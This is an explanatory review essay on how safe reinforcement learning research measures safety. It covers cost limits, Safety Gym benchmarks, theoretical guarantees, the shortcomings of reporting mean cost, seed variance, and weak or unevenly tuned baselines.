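# Baselines and simulation-only evidence in safe reinforcement learning research

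## What a safe reinforcement learning paper claims and how it tests the claim

Safe reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning that trains controllers to do a task well while keeping unsafe events below a limit. The usual intended applications are robots, self-driving cars, drones and power grids, where a mistake can injure someone or break something. Most papers in the field follow a similar pattern, as do those in learning-based control, a neighbouring field of control engineering in which part of the model or controller comes from data. They propose a method, sometimes prove a theorem about it, and compare it with a few other methods, known as baselines, on a few simulated systems. If the new method collects more reward with an acceptable amount of unsafe behaviour, the paper reports an advance.

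How much such a comparison shows about safety depends on the paper's definition of safety, and stating that definition precisely requires some vocabulary.

### Reward, cost and the cost limit

In reinforcement learning, a controller improves by trial and error. At each time step it receives an observation, such as a robot's speed and the distances to nearby objects. The controller's policy, usually a neural network, maps this observation to an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a number called the reward. The episode ends after a fixed number of steps or a terminal event, and its total reward is called the return. Training repeats this for thousands or millions of episodes, each time adjusting the network's weights to favour actions that led to higher returns. Early in training, the actions are close to random.

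Nothing in that loop concerns safety. Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give two reasons against the obvious fix, which is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever something unsafe happens. First, a designer cannot know in advance what size of penalty will produce a given level of safety. If the penalty is too small, the policy learns to accept the damage, and if it is too large, the policy may learn nothing. Second, a fixed penalty does not address safety during training. Later evidence supports the first reason. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, found that an ordinary algorithm with a safety penalty did about as well as their own constrained method on a humanoid robot squatting task, provided the penalty had the right weight. The right weight varied a great deal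 from task to task, and they saw no clear way to choose it in advance.

The alternative is to keep two tallies. Besides the reward, the environment issues a cost, typically 1 for an unsafe step and 0 for any other, and the designer names a cost limit d, the largest average cost per episode that is acceptable. This gives the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), the field's standard formal problem:

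maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

Here π is the policy, J_R(π) its expected return and J_C(π) its expected total cost in an episode. "Expected" means averaged over the randomness in the starting position, the environment and the policy's choices. Many papers also discount, multiplying the reward and cost at step t by γ^t for some γ slightly below 1, so that later steps count for less. Part of the appeal of this formulation is that the constraint has the same mathematical form as the objective (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024, *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*), so the methods that estimate return can also estimate cost.

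Lagrangian methods, the most common way of solving the problem, fold the constraint back into a single objective:

J_R(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d), with λ ≥ 0

Training changes the policy to raise this quantity and changes the multiplier λ to lower it. While the policy's cost is above the limit, the bracket is positive, so λ grows and each unsafe step is penalised more heavily. Once the cost drops below the limit, λ shrinks towards zero. The training process therefore sets the size of the penalty. Because λ grows only when the estimated cost is already over the limit, the method corrects violations after they occur. The exact rule for updating λ matters a good deal in practice. Researchers often add the multiplier to proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a general-purpose training algorithm, and call the result PPO-Lagrangian.

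*Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) presents its method, CPO, as the first general-purpose method of its kind to guarantee near-satisfaction of the constraint at every update. At each update, CPO searches the policies close to the current one whose estimated cost stays within the limit, looking for the one with the highest estimated return.

### Filters and conventional controllers

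Other methods leave the learned policy unchanged and place a safety filter between it and the plant (the physical or simulated system under control). The filter monitors each command and changes it only when safety requires. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) reviews filters that rely on a backup manoeuvre known to be safe, such as braking to a halt. In one, model predictive shielding, the filter predicts what would happen if the plant followed the policy's command for one control interval and then switched to the backup. The filter allows the command if the predicted path stays safe and ends in a state from which the backup can keep the plant safe indefinitely. Otherwise, the backup takes over. The prediction requires a model of how the plant moves, which many reinforcement learning methods don't use.

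Papers repeatedly compare learned controllers with two conventional ones. A PID controller acts on the present error, its accumulated sum and its rate of change. It is simple and uses no neural network, but its basic form does not account for constraints. At every time step, model predictive control (MPC) uses a model of the plant to plan a short sequence of commands that respects explicit limits, applies only the first command, and then plans again from the plant's new state. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) describes robust versions of MPC that tighten the limits used in planning so that the real plant stays within the true limits under any disturbance up to a known size.

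Brunke and colleagues distinguish control engineering, which starts with a model and derives guarantees for known operating conditions, from reinforcement learning, which starts with data and gives up guarantees to gain adaptability. Much of learning-based control lies in between, using data to fill in what a rough model is missing.

### Safety Gym and Safety-Gymnasium

Much safe reinforcement learning research has tested its methods in Safety Gym, a suite of simulated environments that Ray and colleagues released from OpenAI in 2019, or in a descendant of it. Safety Gym runs on the physics simulator MuJoCo and offers three robots. Point moves in a flat plane, with one actuator for turning and one for driving. Car has two independently driven wheels. Doggo has four legs with three controls in each. Each robot can face three tasks: reach a series of goal positions (Goal), press a series of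 highlighted buttons (Button), or push a box to a series of places (Push). Every combination of robot and task comes at three levels of difficulty. The lowest level contains no dangers, which leaves 18 environments with something to avoid. The layout changes at random at the start of each episode, so a policy cannot succeed by memorising a route.

The five kinds of danger are hazards, vases, pillars, wrong buttons and moving objects called "gremlins". Vases are small blocks that the robot should not touch or shift, and pillars are rigid obstacles. Hazards, the most common kind, are non-physical circles on the floor. A robot can drive through one without any effect on its motion, and the only consequence is that the simulator records a cost. In the first constrained level of the Goal task, the robot incurs a cost only by entering hazards. The level also contains a vase, but hitting it adds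 no cost.

By default, the cost is 1 for a step with any unsafe interaction and 0 otherwise. In the benchmark experiments, Ray and colleagues merged all the dangers into that one signal, so a step in contact with two dangers at once still costs 1. The cost doesn't depend on severity either, so grazing a gremlin for one step costs as much as ramming it for one step, and idling inside a painted circle for two steps costs more than either. Ray and colleagues say that their environments are inspired by practical safety problems in robotics but are not exact simulations of them.

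Safety Gym's interface to MuJoCo was not updated after 2021, and Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023) rebuilt the suite on current software in its successor, *Safety-Gymnasium*. They kept the Point, Car and Doggo robots, adjusting the first two to stop them oscillating, and added a racing car and an ant-like walker. New tasks include running as fast as possible under a speed limit and circling without crossing a boundary. Some versions have camera input, others have several agents, and in a separate set two robotic hands handle a ball. Ji and colleagues also published a library of 16 algorithms and ran them across 54 environments. Safety-Gymnasium retains the hazards, vases, pillars and gremlins of 2019 and still scores safety as accumulated cost. Newer suites include *CRAX* (2026), which was built for speed.

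### What a limit of 25 permits

In their own experiments Ray and colleagues used episodes of 1,000 steps and a cost limit of 25. Divide one by the other:

25 / 1,000 = 0.025

A policy that spends 2.5% of its steps in an unsafe state therefore satisfies the constraint exactly.

A policy can satisfy the safety constraint and still have accidents. If each step had an independent 2.5% chance of being unsafe, the chance of getting through 1,000 steps without an unsafe one would be 0.975^1,000, or about one in a hundred billion. Real unsafe steps are not independent (a robot that enters a hazard circle tends to spend several steps crossing it), so clean episodes are much more likely than that. The same total cost of 25 could come from one slow crossing or 25 separate collisions.

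A limit of 25 is acceptable in Safety Gym, which supplies the costs and leaves the limit to the designer. Any number will do when the hazards are painted circles in a simulator. But it would be a mistake to use the word "safe" in the same sense where an unsafe step is a collision with a person.

### Four claims that share a word

The field has no single definition of safety. In *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Gu, Yang and colleagues (2022) collect five, ranging from the dictionary definition to a requirement that the agent always be able to undo what it has done. A different division is more useful for reading experimental papers, because they tend to argue for one kind of safety and measure another. For example, Ray and colleagues open with the principle that robots working with people should never injure them during exploration, but their formal constraint limits an average.

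The weakest claim is that a policy is safe on average after training. In a CMDP, this means that the trained policy's mean cost over many episodes is at or below d. Brunke and colleagues sort safety into three levels, in which constraints are encouraged, hold with a stated probability, or always hold. They put the CMDP's constraint on expected cost in the lowest level.

A stronger claim is that the policy is safe at every step, so that no unsafe state ever occurs. Several of the seven constraint formulations in the survey by Wachi and colleagues demand something like this with probability one. A common compromise, the chance constraint, asks that a whole episode pass without an unsafe state with probability at least 1 − δ, for instance 95%. There is a bridge from averages to chance constraints, since the probability of at least one unsafe step can never exceed the expected number of unsafe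 steps:

P(at least one unsafe step) ≤ E[number of unsafe steps]

A designer who wants 95% of episodes to be free of violations can use an ordinary cost limit if it is set to 0.05, which is 500 times stricter than a limit of 25. With a limit of 25, the inequality shows only that the probability of a violation is at most 25, which is uninformative because no probability exceeds 1. Wachi and colleagues observe that the strictest formulations, which require safety with certainty, usually end with lower reward.

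Safety during training concerns every policy the agent follows while learning, not just the final one. Ray and colleagues measure it with the cost rate, the total cost of a training run divided by its total number of steps. With their settings, a run that respects the limit on average has a cost rate of 0.025. They trained Point and Car for ten million steps, so such a run may contain 250,000 unsafe steps. That harms nobody in a simulator but would be unacceptable on a real machine, and Ray and colleagues concede that standard methods of this type "must continually experience unsafe events in order to learn about them". Some researchers therefore study constraints that must hold even during learning. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) requires them to hold almost surely, with planetary exploration and healthcare as the motivating cases.

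Wachi and colleagues record whether each method's safety guarantee covers training, the period after convergence, or both. They list no guarantee for either period for CPO and PPO-Lagrangian, two well-known methods. The original CPO paper, however, claims guarantees "all throughout training". The disagreement is about what counts as a guarantee, and the mathematics of CPO's bound partly settles it.

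Finally, a policy may be safe on the physical machine. This does not follow from the other three when their evidence comes from a simulator, because the machine's friction, delays and sensor errors differ from the simulated ones. Safety on hardware also has to be measured separately, because someone must detect and count events, such as a robot crossing a boundary, that a simulator records exactly. For a long time few papers tested policies on hardware. Brunke and colleagues judged in 2021 that much of the work on CMDPs remained confined to "rather naive simulated tasks", and Gu and colleagues wrote a year later that most applications of reinforcement learning were merely simulations. Some papers do include hardware trials. Mestres and colleagues, for example, put policies trained in simulation onto a humanoid robot and a small drone with no further training.

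### What a theorem covers

Many papers support their safety claims with both a proof and an experiment. The two are evidence for different things, which readers can easily miss. A theorem holds for certain, but only for systems and algorithms that meet its assumptions. An experiment is evidence only about the code the researchers ran and the systems they ran it on.

CPO shows the difference well. Achiam and colleagues prove that after an update the new policy's discounted cost is at most

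d + √(2δ) · γ · ε / (1 − γ)²

where δ now stands for how far the policy may move in one update, γ is the discount factor, and ε measures how much the new choice of actions changes expected future cost in the worst possible state. The second term is the permitted overshoot. Take γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, by way of illustration. The overshoot comes to about 1,400 times ε. But with a cost of at most 1 per step, total discounted cost can never exceed 1 / (1 − 0.99) = 100. As soon as ε passes roughly 0.07, the bound allows more cost than the environment is able to produce. It is a true statement that rules nothing out.

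The update in CPO's code also differs from the update in the theorem. Achiam and colleagues first derive an update that would satisfy the constraint outright, but its steps would be too small to be practical. They replace it with CPO, which the code only approximates. Ji and colleagues note that these approximations can occasionally produce inappropriate policy updates. If a guarantee is supposed to keep cost below the limit, Wachi and colleagues therefore seem right to leave the guarantee column blank for CPO.

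Nine years on, the gap is still there, though authors are more open about it. Mestres and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the constraint violation stays small throughout training if each update draws on enough episodes. For a policy with p adjustable parameters, one of the theorem's two conditions on the number of episodes N is

N ≥ 2pB² log(4p/δ) / ε²

with B a bound on each component of the estimated gradient, ε the sampling error one will tolerate and δ the allowed chance of failure at each update. Put in p = 100,000, B = 1, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01 (again illustrative values) and N is about 350 million episodes for a single update. The chances of failure also add up over updates, so with δ = 0.01 the guarantee is empty after a hundred of them. Mestres and colleagues state plainly that their experiments do not meet this condition or the one on step size. They state too that their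 estimates carry biases they cannot tightly bound. Even the constraint changed between theory and practice: training tended to stall under the direct chance constraint, so they substituted a cumulative cost designed to imply it.

Filters and robust MPC have firmer theorems, but those theorems assume that the model of the plant is accurate, or wrong by no more than a known amount. More generally, as Brunke and colleagues write, safety guarantees can only come from the assumptions and structure in the problem setup. Where the assumptions fail or nobody has checked them, a theorem may still explain why a method is promising, but the evidence that the resulting controller is safe has to come from experiments.

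### The chain of evidence

That experimental evidence has six parts: the safety figure, the rival methods, the tuning, the plant, the simulator and the hardware trial. Any one can be flawed even when the others are sound. The safety figure may measure average cost accurately but hide the rare episode that matters. The rival methods may be outdated or lack information that the new method uses. Good rivals may also lose because the researchers spent much longer tuning their own method. Even if the comparison is fair, the plant may be so simple, such as a point moving among painted circles, that the ranking does not carry over to a harder one. A more realistic plant may still be simulated with the wrong friction or delays. A hardware trial avoids the simulator's errors, but it may consist of a few short runs in a cleared room, too few to reveal a failure that happens once in a thousand runs.

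## What the reported safety figure averages over

A results table in safe reinforcement learning usually gives each method one safety number per task, its mean cost. Researchers arrive at that number in three stages. They add up the unsafe steps in an episode, average those totals over many episodes, and average again over several training runs that are identical except for the seed, the number that fixes a run's randomness. With S seeds and E episodes per seed:

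mean cost = (1/S) Σ_s (1/E) Σ_e Σ_t c(s, e, t)

Here c(s, e, t) is the cost at step t of episode e, under the policy trained with seed s.

A mean of 20 steps per episode inside hazards can describe ten policies that each spend 20 steps in one hazard every episode. It can also describe policies that avoid hazards in 19 episodes out of 20 and spend 400 steps in them in the other one. Or nine of the ten policies may never enter a hazard while the tenth averages 200 steps. Anyone choosing a controller for a real machine would want to know which case applies, but they can't tell from the mean alone.

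### Episodes of one policy

Some papers do publish enough to show how cost varies around the mean. *Sauté RL* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) trained a simulated car to reach a goal near a fixed unsafe region, with a cost of 1 for every step inside the region. Several of its methods build on trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), a general-purpose training algorithm that limits how much the policy can change in one update. TRPO-Lagrangian adds the usual multiplier, and PID-Lagrangian adjusts that multiplier with a PID controller. Besides the mean, the paper reports two quantiles. The 90% quantile is the cost that nine episodes in ten do not exceed.

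| Method | Mean cost | 90% quantile | 99% quantile |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO, no constraint | 19.88 | 52 | 68.02 |
| CPO | 16.75 | 53 | 73 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 16.65 | 51 | 64.07 |
| PID-Lagrangian | 13.72 | 48 | 83 |
| Sauté TRPO | 0.22 | 0 | 0 |

Reading the table requires knowing the cost limit, which Sootla and colleagues set to the average cost of unconstrained TRPO. This gave a limit of 20 for the Point robot. The car's average was 19.88, so its limit is also about 20.

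TRPO-Lagrangian comfortably passes the usual standard, with a mean cost of 16.65. Yet about one episode in ten has a cost of 51 or more, over two and a half times the limit. Those episodes alone contribute at least 5.1 to the mean, which stays below the limit because the other episodes average at most 12.8.

Adding the constraint to TRPO lowered the mean by 16% but the 90% quantile only from 52 to 51 steps. The limit equalled what unconstrained TRPO already achieves, so the Lagrangian method had almost nothing to correct, and a stricter limit might have improved the bad episodes too. The ranking of methods also depends on which statistic is used. PID-Lagrangian has a lower mean than CPO and TRPO-Lagrangian but the highest 99% quantile in the table.

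All these figures come from data collected during training, because Sootla and colleagues wanted to match the protocol of earlier work on PID-Lagrangian. For most of their other results, they saved the policies and tested each on 100 fresh episodes.

The paper's own method, Sauté, gives the policy an extra input, the cost budget remaining in the current episode. Once the budget runs out, a fixed penalty replaces the normal reward. The aim is to keep every episode within budget with probability one. In the car task, Sauté came close, with slightly less reward than TRPO-Lagrangian (2.81 against 2.91). However, its 99% quantile of cost was 0, which means that at most one episode in a hundred had any cost. For the mean to reach 0.22, those episodes must have averaged about 22 or more, which is above the limit and can't be inferred from either figure alone.

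The spread can come from chance, such as an unlucky starting position, but Sootla and colleagues show that it can also result from a policy that optimally solves the problem the designer posed. In their double pendulum task, which has deterministic physics, policies trained with CPO and TRPO-Lagrangian favoured reward from some starting positions and safety from others. The limit held on average, but some episodes looked like those of a policy with no constraint at all. A limit on the average lets safer episodes offset less safe ones, so a policy that maximises reward will be less safe in the episodes where that gains the most reward.

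### Steps within an episode

Summing cost over an episode discards the order of the steps. Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024) illustrate this in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* with two paths of similar total cost through a forbidden region. The longest run of unsafe steps is 8 on one path and 3 on the other. They argue that the longer run is worse because a prolonged violation does more harm than a few brief ones and gives the policy less information about where the boundary lies.

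Their measure, expected maximum consecutive cost steps (EMCC), takes the longest unsafe stretch in each episode and divides it by the length of the episode. In a 50-step episode the two paths would score 0.16 and 0.06. The next step is to take the highest score in each batch of episodes that the algorithm collects between updates:

MCC = max over episodes in the batch of (longest unsafe stretch / episode length)

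EMCC is the average of this over many batches. To focus on the worst behaviour, one can average only the highest-scoring batches, such as the top tenth. Eckel and colleagues compute EMCC separately for each third of training.

In the hardest version of the test task, the goal is to move a point as close as possible to the centre of a forbidden disc. CPO and WCSAC, a method designed to limit the cost of bad episodes, both had a cost rate of 0.11 over training. In the last third of training, however, CPO's EMCC was 0.20 and WCSAC's was 0.50. WCSAC's worst episodes therefore included unsafe stretches lasting about half the episode, compared with about a fifth for CPO, a difference that the cost rate does not show.

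Dividing by episode length also keeps a method from appearing safer just because its episodes end early. A simulated hopping robot that falls over after 100 steps can accumulate at most 100 unsafe steps. In the hopper task, TRPO-Lagrangian began training with a lower cost per episode than a rival method, largely because its episodes were much shorter. But its early training was less safe as measured by EMCC (0.85 against 0.76 for the rival).

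Because EMCC takes the maximum over a batch, it tends to grow with batch size, which varied in these experiments. CPO and TRPO-Lagrangian collected 10 or 20 episodes at a time, while WCSAC and the other methods that reuse old experience collected one. This put CPO at a disadvantage in the comparison with WCSAC, so that result stands. The difference matters more on a circling task from Safety-Gymnasium, where SAC-Lagrangian, which collects single episodes, scored 0.21 in the last third of training and TRPO-Lagrangian scored 0.58. Eckel and colleagues take this as evidence that SAC-Lagrangian explored more safely, but a third of its training steps were unsafe, twice the share for TRPO-Lagrangian, and its final policy had an average cost of 182, compared with 75. A robot that briefly crosses a boundary on every lap has many unsafe stretches, but each one is short. EMCC is therefore useful alongside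 the mean but a poor substitute for it. Eckel and colleagues recommend reading it together with the cost curve in at least one case, when a policy has settled on a short cut through the forbidden region.

### The whole of training or the final policy

Each seed yields a long series of policies, since the policy changes at every update, and papers differ on which ones they measure. The formula at the start of this section assumes only one policy per seed.

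Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) distinguished two views of how to evaluate reinforcement learning in general. One is that learning never ends, so the average should cover the whole process. The other is that training exists to produce a policy, so only that policy's performance counts. For safety, the choice between them depends on where training happens. Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025) explicitly adopt the second view in *SB-TRPO*, assuming that training takes place in a simulator or some other controlled setting.

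A method can look safe by the average cost of its final policies but not by its record during training, or the reverse. In Eckel and colleagues' hopper task, CPO's final policies had an average cost of 18.73, under the limit of 25, but 12% of all steps during training were unsafe. In a Goal task, CPO's cost rate over training was 0.01, well under the permitted 0.025, but its final policies had an average cost of 42.6.

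That last number is rough because it rests on three seeds with ten test episodes each. Another figure published beside it puts the average cost of the worse half of the test episodes at 85.2, exactly twice the overall mean of 42.6. Costs cannot be negative, so every episode in the better half must have had zero cost, and the mean does not describe a typical episode.

Papers also differ in how they measure "final" performance. Eckel and colleagues ran test episodes after training, while Wagner and colleagues averaged the last 50 episodes of training. *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues, 2025), which compares ways of setting the multiplier on eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks, averages over the last 5% of training. That window covers nearly 90 successive versions of the policy, because runs last 35 million steps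 and a new round of updates starts every 20,000. The average is steadier than one from a handful of test episodes, but Spoor and colleagues point out that Lagrangian methods tend to oscillate around the limit. A policy whose cost swings between 5 and 45 during the window would average 25, but a user would deploy only one version, whose cost could be anywhere in that range.

### Policies trained with different seeds

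The seed determines the network's initial weights, the random actions the policy takes, and often the layouts it encounters. In 2017 two papers showed that the seed's effects persist over millions of steps.

*Reproducibility of Benchmarked Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks for Continuous Control* (2017) found that two averages of five runs each could differ substantially when only the random seeds changed. It also noted that several well-known codebases contained routines for finding the best seed. A researcher could therefore choose seeds that make a new method look better, or a rival look worse, without changing either algorithm.

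Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) give the better-known demonstration in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*. They trained TRPO ten times on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, with the same settings and different seeds, then split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group. The two learning curves looked as if they came from different algorithms, and the difference was significant on a standard test (t = −9.09, p = 0.0016). That p-value deserves some caution, since ten runs can form two groups of five in 126 ways and the paper shows one of them. But the experiment shows that an honest researcher with five seeds per method could have published a clear improvement when both methods were TRPO with identical settings.

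Henderson and colleagues also found large differences that were not statistically significant. On a walking task, the algorithm ACKTR beat DDPG by 44%, but the 95% interval for that difference ran from −81% to +112%.

The interval comes from the bootstrap, which estimates how much an average would change if someone repeated the whole experiment. With five runs, the procedure draws five results at random with replacement, so some runs can appear more than once and others not at all. It averages the five results and repeats this thousands of times. In the simplest version, the interval spans the middle 95% of these averages. When an experiment covers several tasks, researchers resample the runs of each task separately, which is called a stratified bootstrap.

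According to *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018), Henderson and colleagues used five seeds or fewer, as did all the papers they reviewed. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021) reported 100 runs of each of several algorithms on Atari 100k, a benchmark of video games with little practice time, where 3 to 10 runs were usual. With so many runs, one can draw small subsets at random and see how often a typical paper would have reached the wrong conclusion. Comparisons of single averages often led to different conclusions from a fuller statistical analysis. Two members of the team, Agarwal and Castro (2021), warned in *RLiable* that such evaluation standards could create a false impression of rapid progress.

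As a remedy, the 2021 paper proposed reporting bootstrap intervals and replacing the mean with the interquartile mean, which keeps one extreme result from deciding the ranking. *Pessimistic Bootstrapping for Uncertainty-Driven Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) adopted both, and describes the interquartile mean as discarding the top and bottom quarter of the runs and averaging the remaining half.

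That is good advice for returns. For costs it can be harmful. Take eight seeds with these mean costs:

8, 9, 10, 11, 12, 13, 14, 97

The ordinary mean is 21.75. The interquartile mean, which drops the two lowest values (8 and 9) and the two highest (14 and 97), is 11.5. Both means are below the limit of 25, and the interquartile mean is less than half of it, even though one of the eight training runs produced a policy at almost four times the limit. An outlier like 97 is a nuisance when comparing game scores, but in a safety evaluation it is probably the most important number in the list. An interquartile mean of cost is therefore safe to publish only alongside the result of the worst run.

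Safe reinforcement learning papers have moved only a little since 2017. Eckel and colleagues used three seeds, Sootla and colleagues and Wagner and colleagues five, and Spoor and colleagues ten. Suppose that one training run in ten yields a dangerous policy. The chance that a study contains no such run is

0.9³ ≈ 73% with three seeds, 0.9⁵ ≈ 59% with five, and 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35% with ten.

If one training run in ten fails, it takes 29 seeds to have a 95% chance of seeing a failure. Bootstrapping cannot reveal failures missing from the sample, because it only resamples the runs that the researchers already have. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the minimum standard: "A single lucky seed is not evidence." Three successful seeds are little better for estimating how often training fails.

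### A feasible result of 24.85 ± 8.39

Spoor and colleagues count a method as feasible on a task if its mean cost over ten seeds is no higher than the limit, regardless of how much the cost varies between seeds. On a button-pressing task with a limit of 25, the version with PID-controlled multiplier updates had a cost of 24.85 ± 8.39 (mean ± standard deviation). It counts as feasible and is marked as the best method for that task. On a Goal task, the version with plain gradient updates had a cost of 25.52 ± 0.56 and counts as a violation.

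Suppose that the costs of individual runs roughly follow a normal distribution. In the first case the limit lies (25 − 24.85) / 8.39 = 0.02 standard deviations above the mean, so about 49% of runs break it. For the second case the same calculation gives 82%. So far the verdicts look right. But the violations differ enormously in size:

| Result | Verdict at limit 25 | Runs above 25 | Runs above 30 |
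|---|---|---|---|
| 24.85 ± 8.39 | feasible | about 49% | about 27% |
| 25.52 ± 0.56 | violation | about 82% | practically none |

More than a quarter of the training runs in the "feasible" case would exceed the limit by a fifth or more, while almost every run in the other case would land within 7% of it. Few engineers would separate the two results the way the pass mark does. The tasks are different, though, so the table does not show that either update rule is better.

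Ten seeds are also too few to establish the pass. The standard error of the first mean is 8.39 / √10 = 2.65, which gives a 95% interval from about 19 to 31, so a repetition with ten new seeds could easily have exceeded the limit. For the Goal task, the interval is 25.1 to 25.9, which is entirely above the limit, so that violation is real but very small.

The normal curve is a convenience here, and it clearly fails for some of the other results. On a running task with the same limit, the PID version also counts as the best feasible method, with a cost of 16.76 ± 28.28. A normal distribution with those parameters would put more than a quarter of the runs below zero, which is impossible, so the costs must be skewed. For example, nine runs near 8 and one near 97 would produce almost exactly these figures.

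Spoor and colleagues are open about the problem. They write that methods that do well on average may still produce individual runs that violate the constraint, and they ask whether practitioners should train with a stricter limit than the one they need. The normal approximation gives an idea of how much stricter. To keep 95% of runs under 25 with a standard deviation of 8.39, the mean would have to be

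25 − 1.645 × 8.39 ≈ 11.2

or less than half the nominal limit. Even then the guarantee would apply to each run's average, and the individual episodes of a run would still vary around it.

### Measures that keep more of the distribution

The simplest addition to the mean is the share of episodes with no unsafe step at all. Wagner and colleagues call this the safety probability. It splits the mean cost into two factors:

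mean cost = (share of unsafe episodes) × (average cost of an unsafe episode)

In their paper, TRPO-Lagrangian had the same mean cost, 6.3, when a simulated car pushed a box and when a simulated swimmer had to keep below a speed limit. The safety probability was 0.89 for the car and 0.33 for the swimmer. So the car had an accident in one episode out of nine, with an average cost of about 57 in those episodes, while the swimmer broke its limit in two episodes out of three, with an average cost of about 9.

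Safety probability can still hide differences between seeds. Wagner and colleagues report a safety probability of 0.6 ± 0.5 over five seeds for TRPO-Lagrangian on a hopping robot. That is about the widest spread that five numbers between 0 and 1 can have around that mean, so most likely three policies were safe in nearly every episode and two in hardly any.

A robot that stands still is usually safe, so Wagner and colleagues add a second measure, safe reward. It is the average return over all episodes, with the return set to zero in any episode that contains a violation. On a difficult Goal task, their method SB-TRPO and TRPO-Lagrangian had nearly the same mean cost, 18 and 17. TRPO-Lagrangian completed more episodes without a violation (0.79 against 0.68) but collected almost no reward in them, so its safe reward was 0.09 against 1.6 for SB-TRPO. When returns are negative, however, replacing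 one with zero raises the average, so a violation improves the score. CPO's return on this task was −1.5 and its safe reward −1.3. Publishing the raw return as well, as Wagner and colleagues do, lets readers see this effect.

Wagner and colleagues trained all the rival methods with a cost limit of zero and designed their own for the same target, but every method still had accidents on the harder tasks. SB-TRPO, with a safety probability of 0.68, had accidents in almost a third of episodes.

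Other researchers change the constraint to target the bad episodes. An established measure for this is the conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average cost of the worst episodes, for instance the worst 1%. In the car task, Sootla and colleagues also trained a Lagrangian method on CVaR. This lowered the mean cost from 16.65 with TRPO-Lagrangian to 1.02 and the 90% quantile to 0, but the 99% quantile was 39, almost twice the limit.

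Part of the difficulty is that a training algorithm sees few of the episodes it most needs to learn from. Chemingui, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *SteinGate*, argue that estimates of rare events are unstable during training, because the policy keeps changing and the steps of an episode are correlated. Their method therefore avoids estimating the tail directly. The designer specifies a reference distribution of episode costs that would be acceptable, and the algorithm measures how far the policy's actual costs depart from it. The theory rests on a bound of this form:

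E_q[h(C)] ≤ E_p[h(C)] + B · D(q, p)

Here C is the cost of an episode, q its distribution under the current policy, and p the reference distribution. The function h gives extra weight to high costs, B is a constant that depends on h and p, and D is the Stein discrepancy, a measure of distance that one can estimate from sampled episode costs without a formula for q. If the policy's costs stay close to the reference distribution, its tail risk cannot be much larger than the reference's. The algorithm improves reward while the bound is within the permitted risk. When the bound exceeds that level, the algorithm ignores reward and reduces cost until the bound falls back within it.

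Chemingui and colleagues report fewer and milder violations during training than with rival methods, at competitive returns. However, their certificate is limited as evidence of safety in two ways. First, they divide each episode's cost by the limit and cap the result at 1, so with a limit of 25, costs of 26 and 260 both become 1. They do this deliberately because they consider any overrun a failure, but it means the certificate does not capture severity where severity matters. Second, a failure that happens once in a thousand episodes will be missing from 98% of batches of 20, and no calculation on those batches can detect it. The theory allows for sampling error with a margin, but for rare events a meaningful margin requires many episodes.

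### The case for the mean

The best argument for reporting mean cost is that a constrained Markov decision process limits expected cost. A paper proposing a better algorithm for that problem has to show that expected cost stays within the limit, and someone who objects to occasional bad episodes is objecting to the problem, not the algorithm. For some applications, it is also the right problem to solve. Wagner and colleagues, who otherwise reject positive cost limits, accept them for resource consumption and wear and tear. A battery is no worse off if it drains a little more on one trip and a little less on the next, and the operator of a thousand delivery robots may care only about the total repair bill.

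Averages are also convenient for training. The total cost of an episode is a sum over steps, so training a policy to lower the expected total requires only an estimate of the cost still to come. A quantile of the total can't be split into steps this way. Whether another ten unsafe steps matter depends on how many there have already been, which is why Sootla and colleagues had to supply the remaining budget as an extra input. Chemingui and colleagues criticize what they call "expectation myopia" but concede that averages have a computational advantage.

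Finally, the mean needs less data. If the standard deviation of episode costs is about as large as their mean, 100 independent episodes are enough to estimate the mean with a standard error of 10%. To estimate the probability of an event that occurs in 1% of episodes with the same relative precision takes

(1 − 0.01) / (0.01 × 0.1²) = 9,900 episodes

and for an event that occurs in one episode out of a thousand, about 100,000.

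That objection is serious during training, where the algorithm needs a fresh estimate after every update, but much weaker when evaluating a finished policy in a simulator. Ten thousand test episodes of 1,000 steps come to ten million steps, half of what Wagner and colleagues used for a single training run, and testing requires no learning updates. (The calculation is very different on physical hardware, where each trial takes real time and someone has to supervise it.) Reporting the 90% quantile, the share of clean episodes and the worst seed takes even less computation, because researchers who have computed a mean over 100 episodes and five seeds already have the numbers.

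## Comparison with other safe reinforcement learning methods

A mean cost of 18 on a difficult navigation task could be excellent or poor, depending on what other methods achieve on the same task. A paper's claim of an advance therefore rests on the gap between its method's score and the baselines' scores. That gap depends as much on the baselines as on the new method. In most papers the baselines are self-authored, meaning that the researchers who propose the new method also implement, tune and run the baselines.

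### How a rival method ends up weak

A team produces its own baseline results when the papers that introduced the rival methods don't report figures for the tasks and cost limit it wants to use. By then, the team has probably run its own method hundreds of times and knows which settings break it. It then downloads or writes a version of CPO, gets it to run and records the score.

Comparisons tend to favour the new method when its inventors also run the rival method, even if everyone is honest. The inventors look for the cause when a bug lowers their own method's score, but they have less reason to look when a bug lowers the rival's score, because they were hoping for that result.

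Tuning effort is often unequal too, though few papers report by how much. Sootla and colleagues record it in their appendix, without which readers could not judge the imbalance. For their navigation tasks in Safety Gym, they searched over four settings of their own method, Sauté, with three or four values for each (up to 108 combinations), and left CPO and TRPO-Lagrangian at the default settings. They ended up training Sauté on 10,000 steps of experience at a time instead of the default 1,000. On two other tasks, they searched over settings for TRPO-Lagrangian and left Sauté at its defaults.

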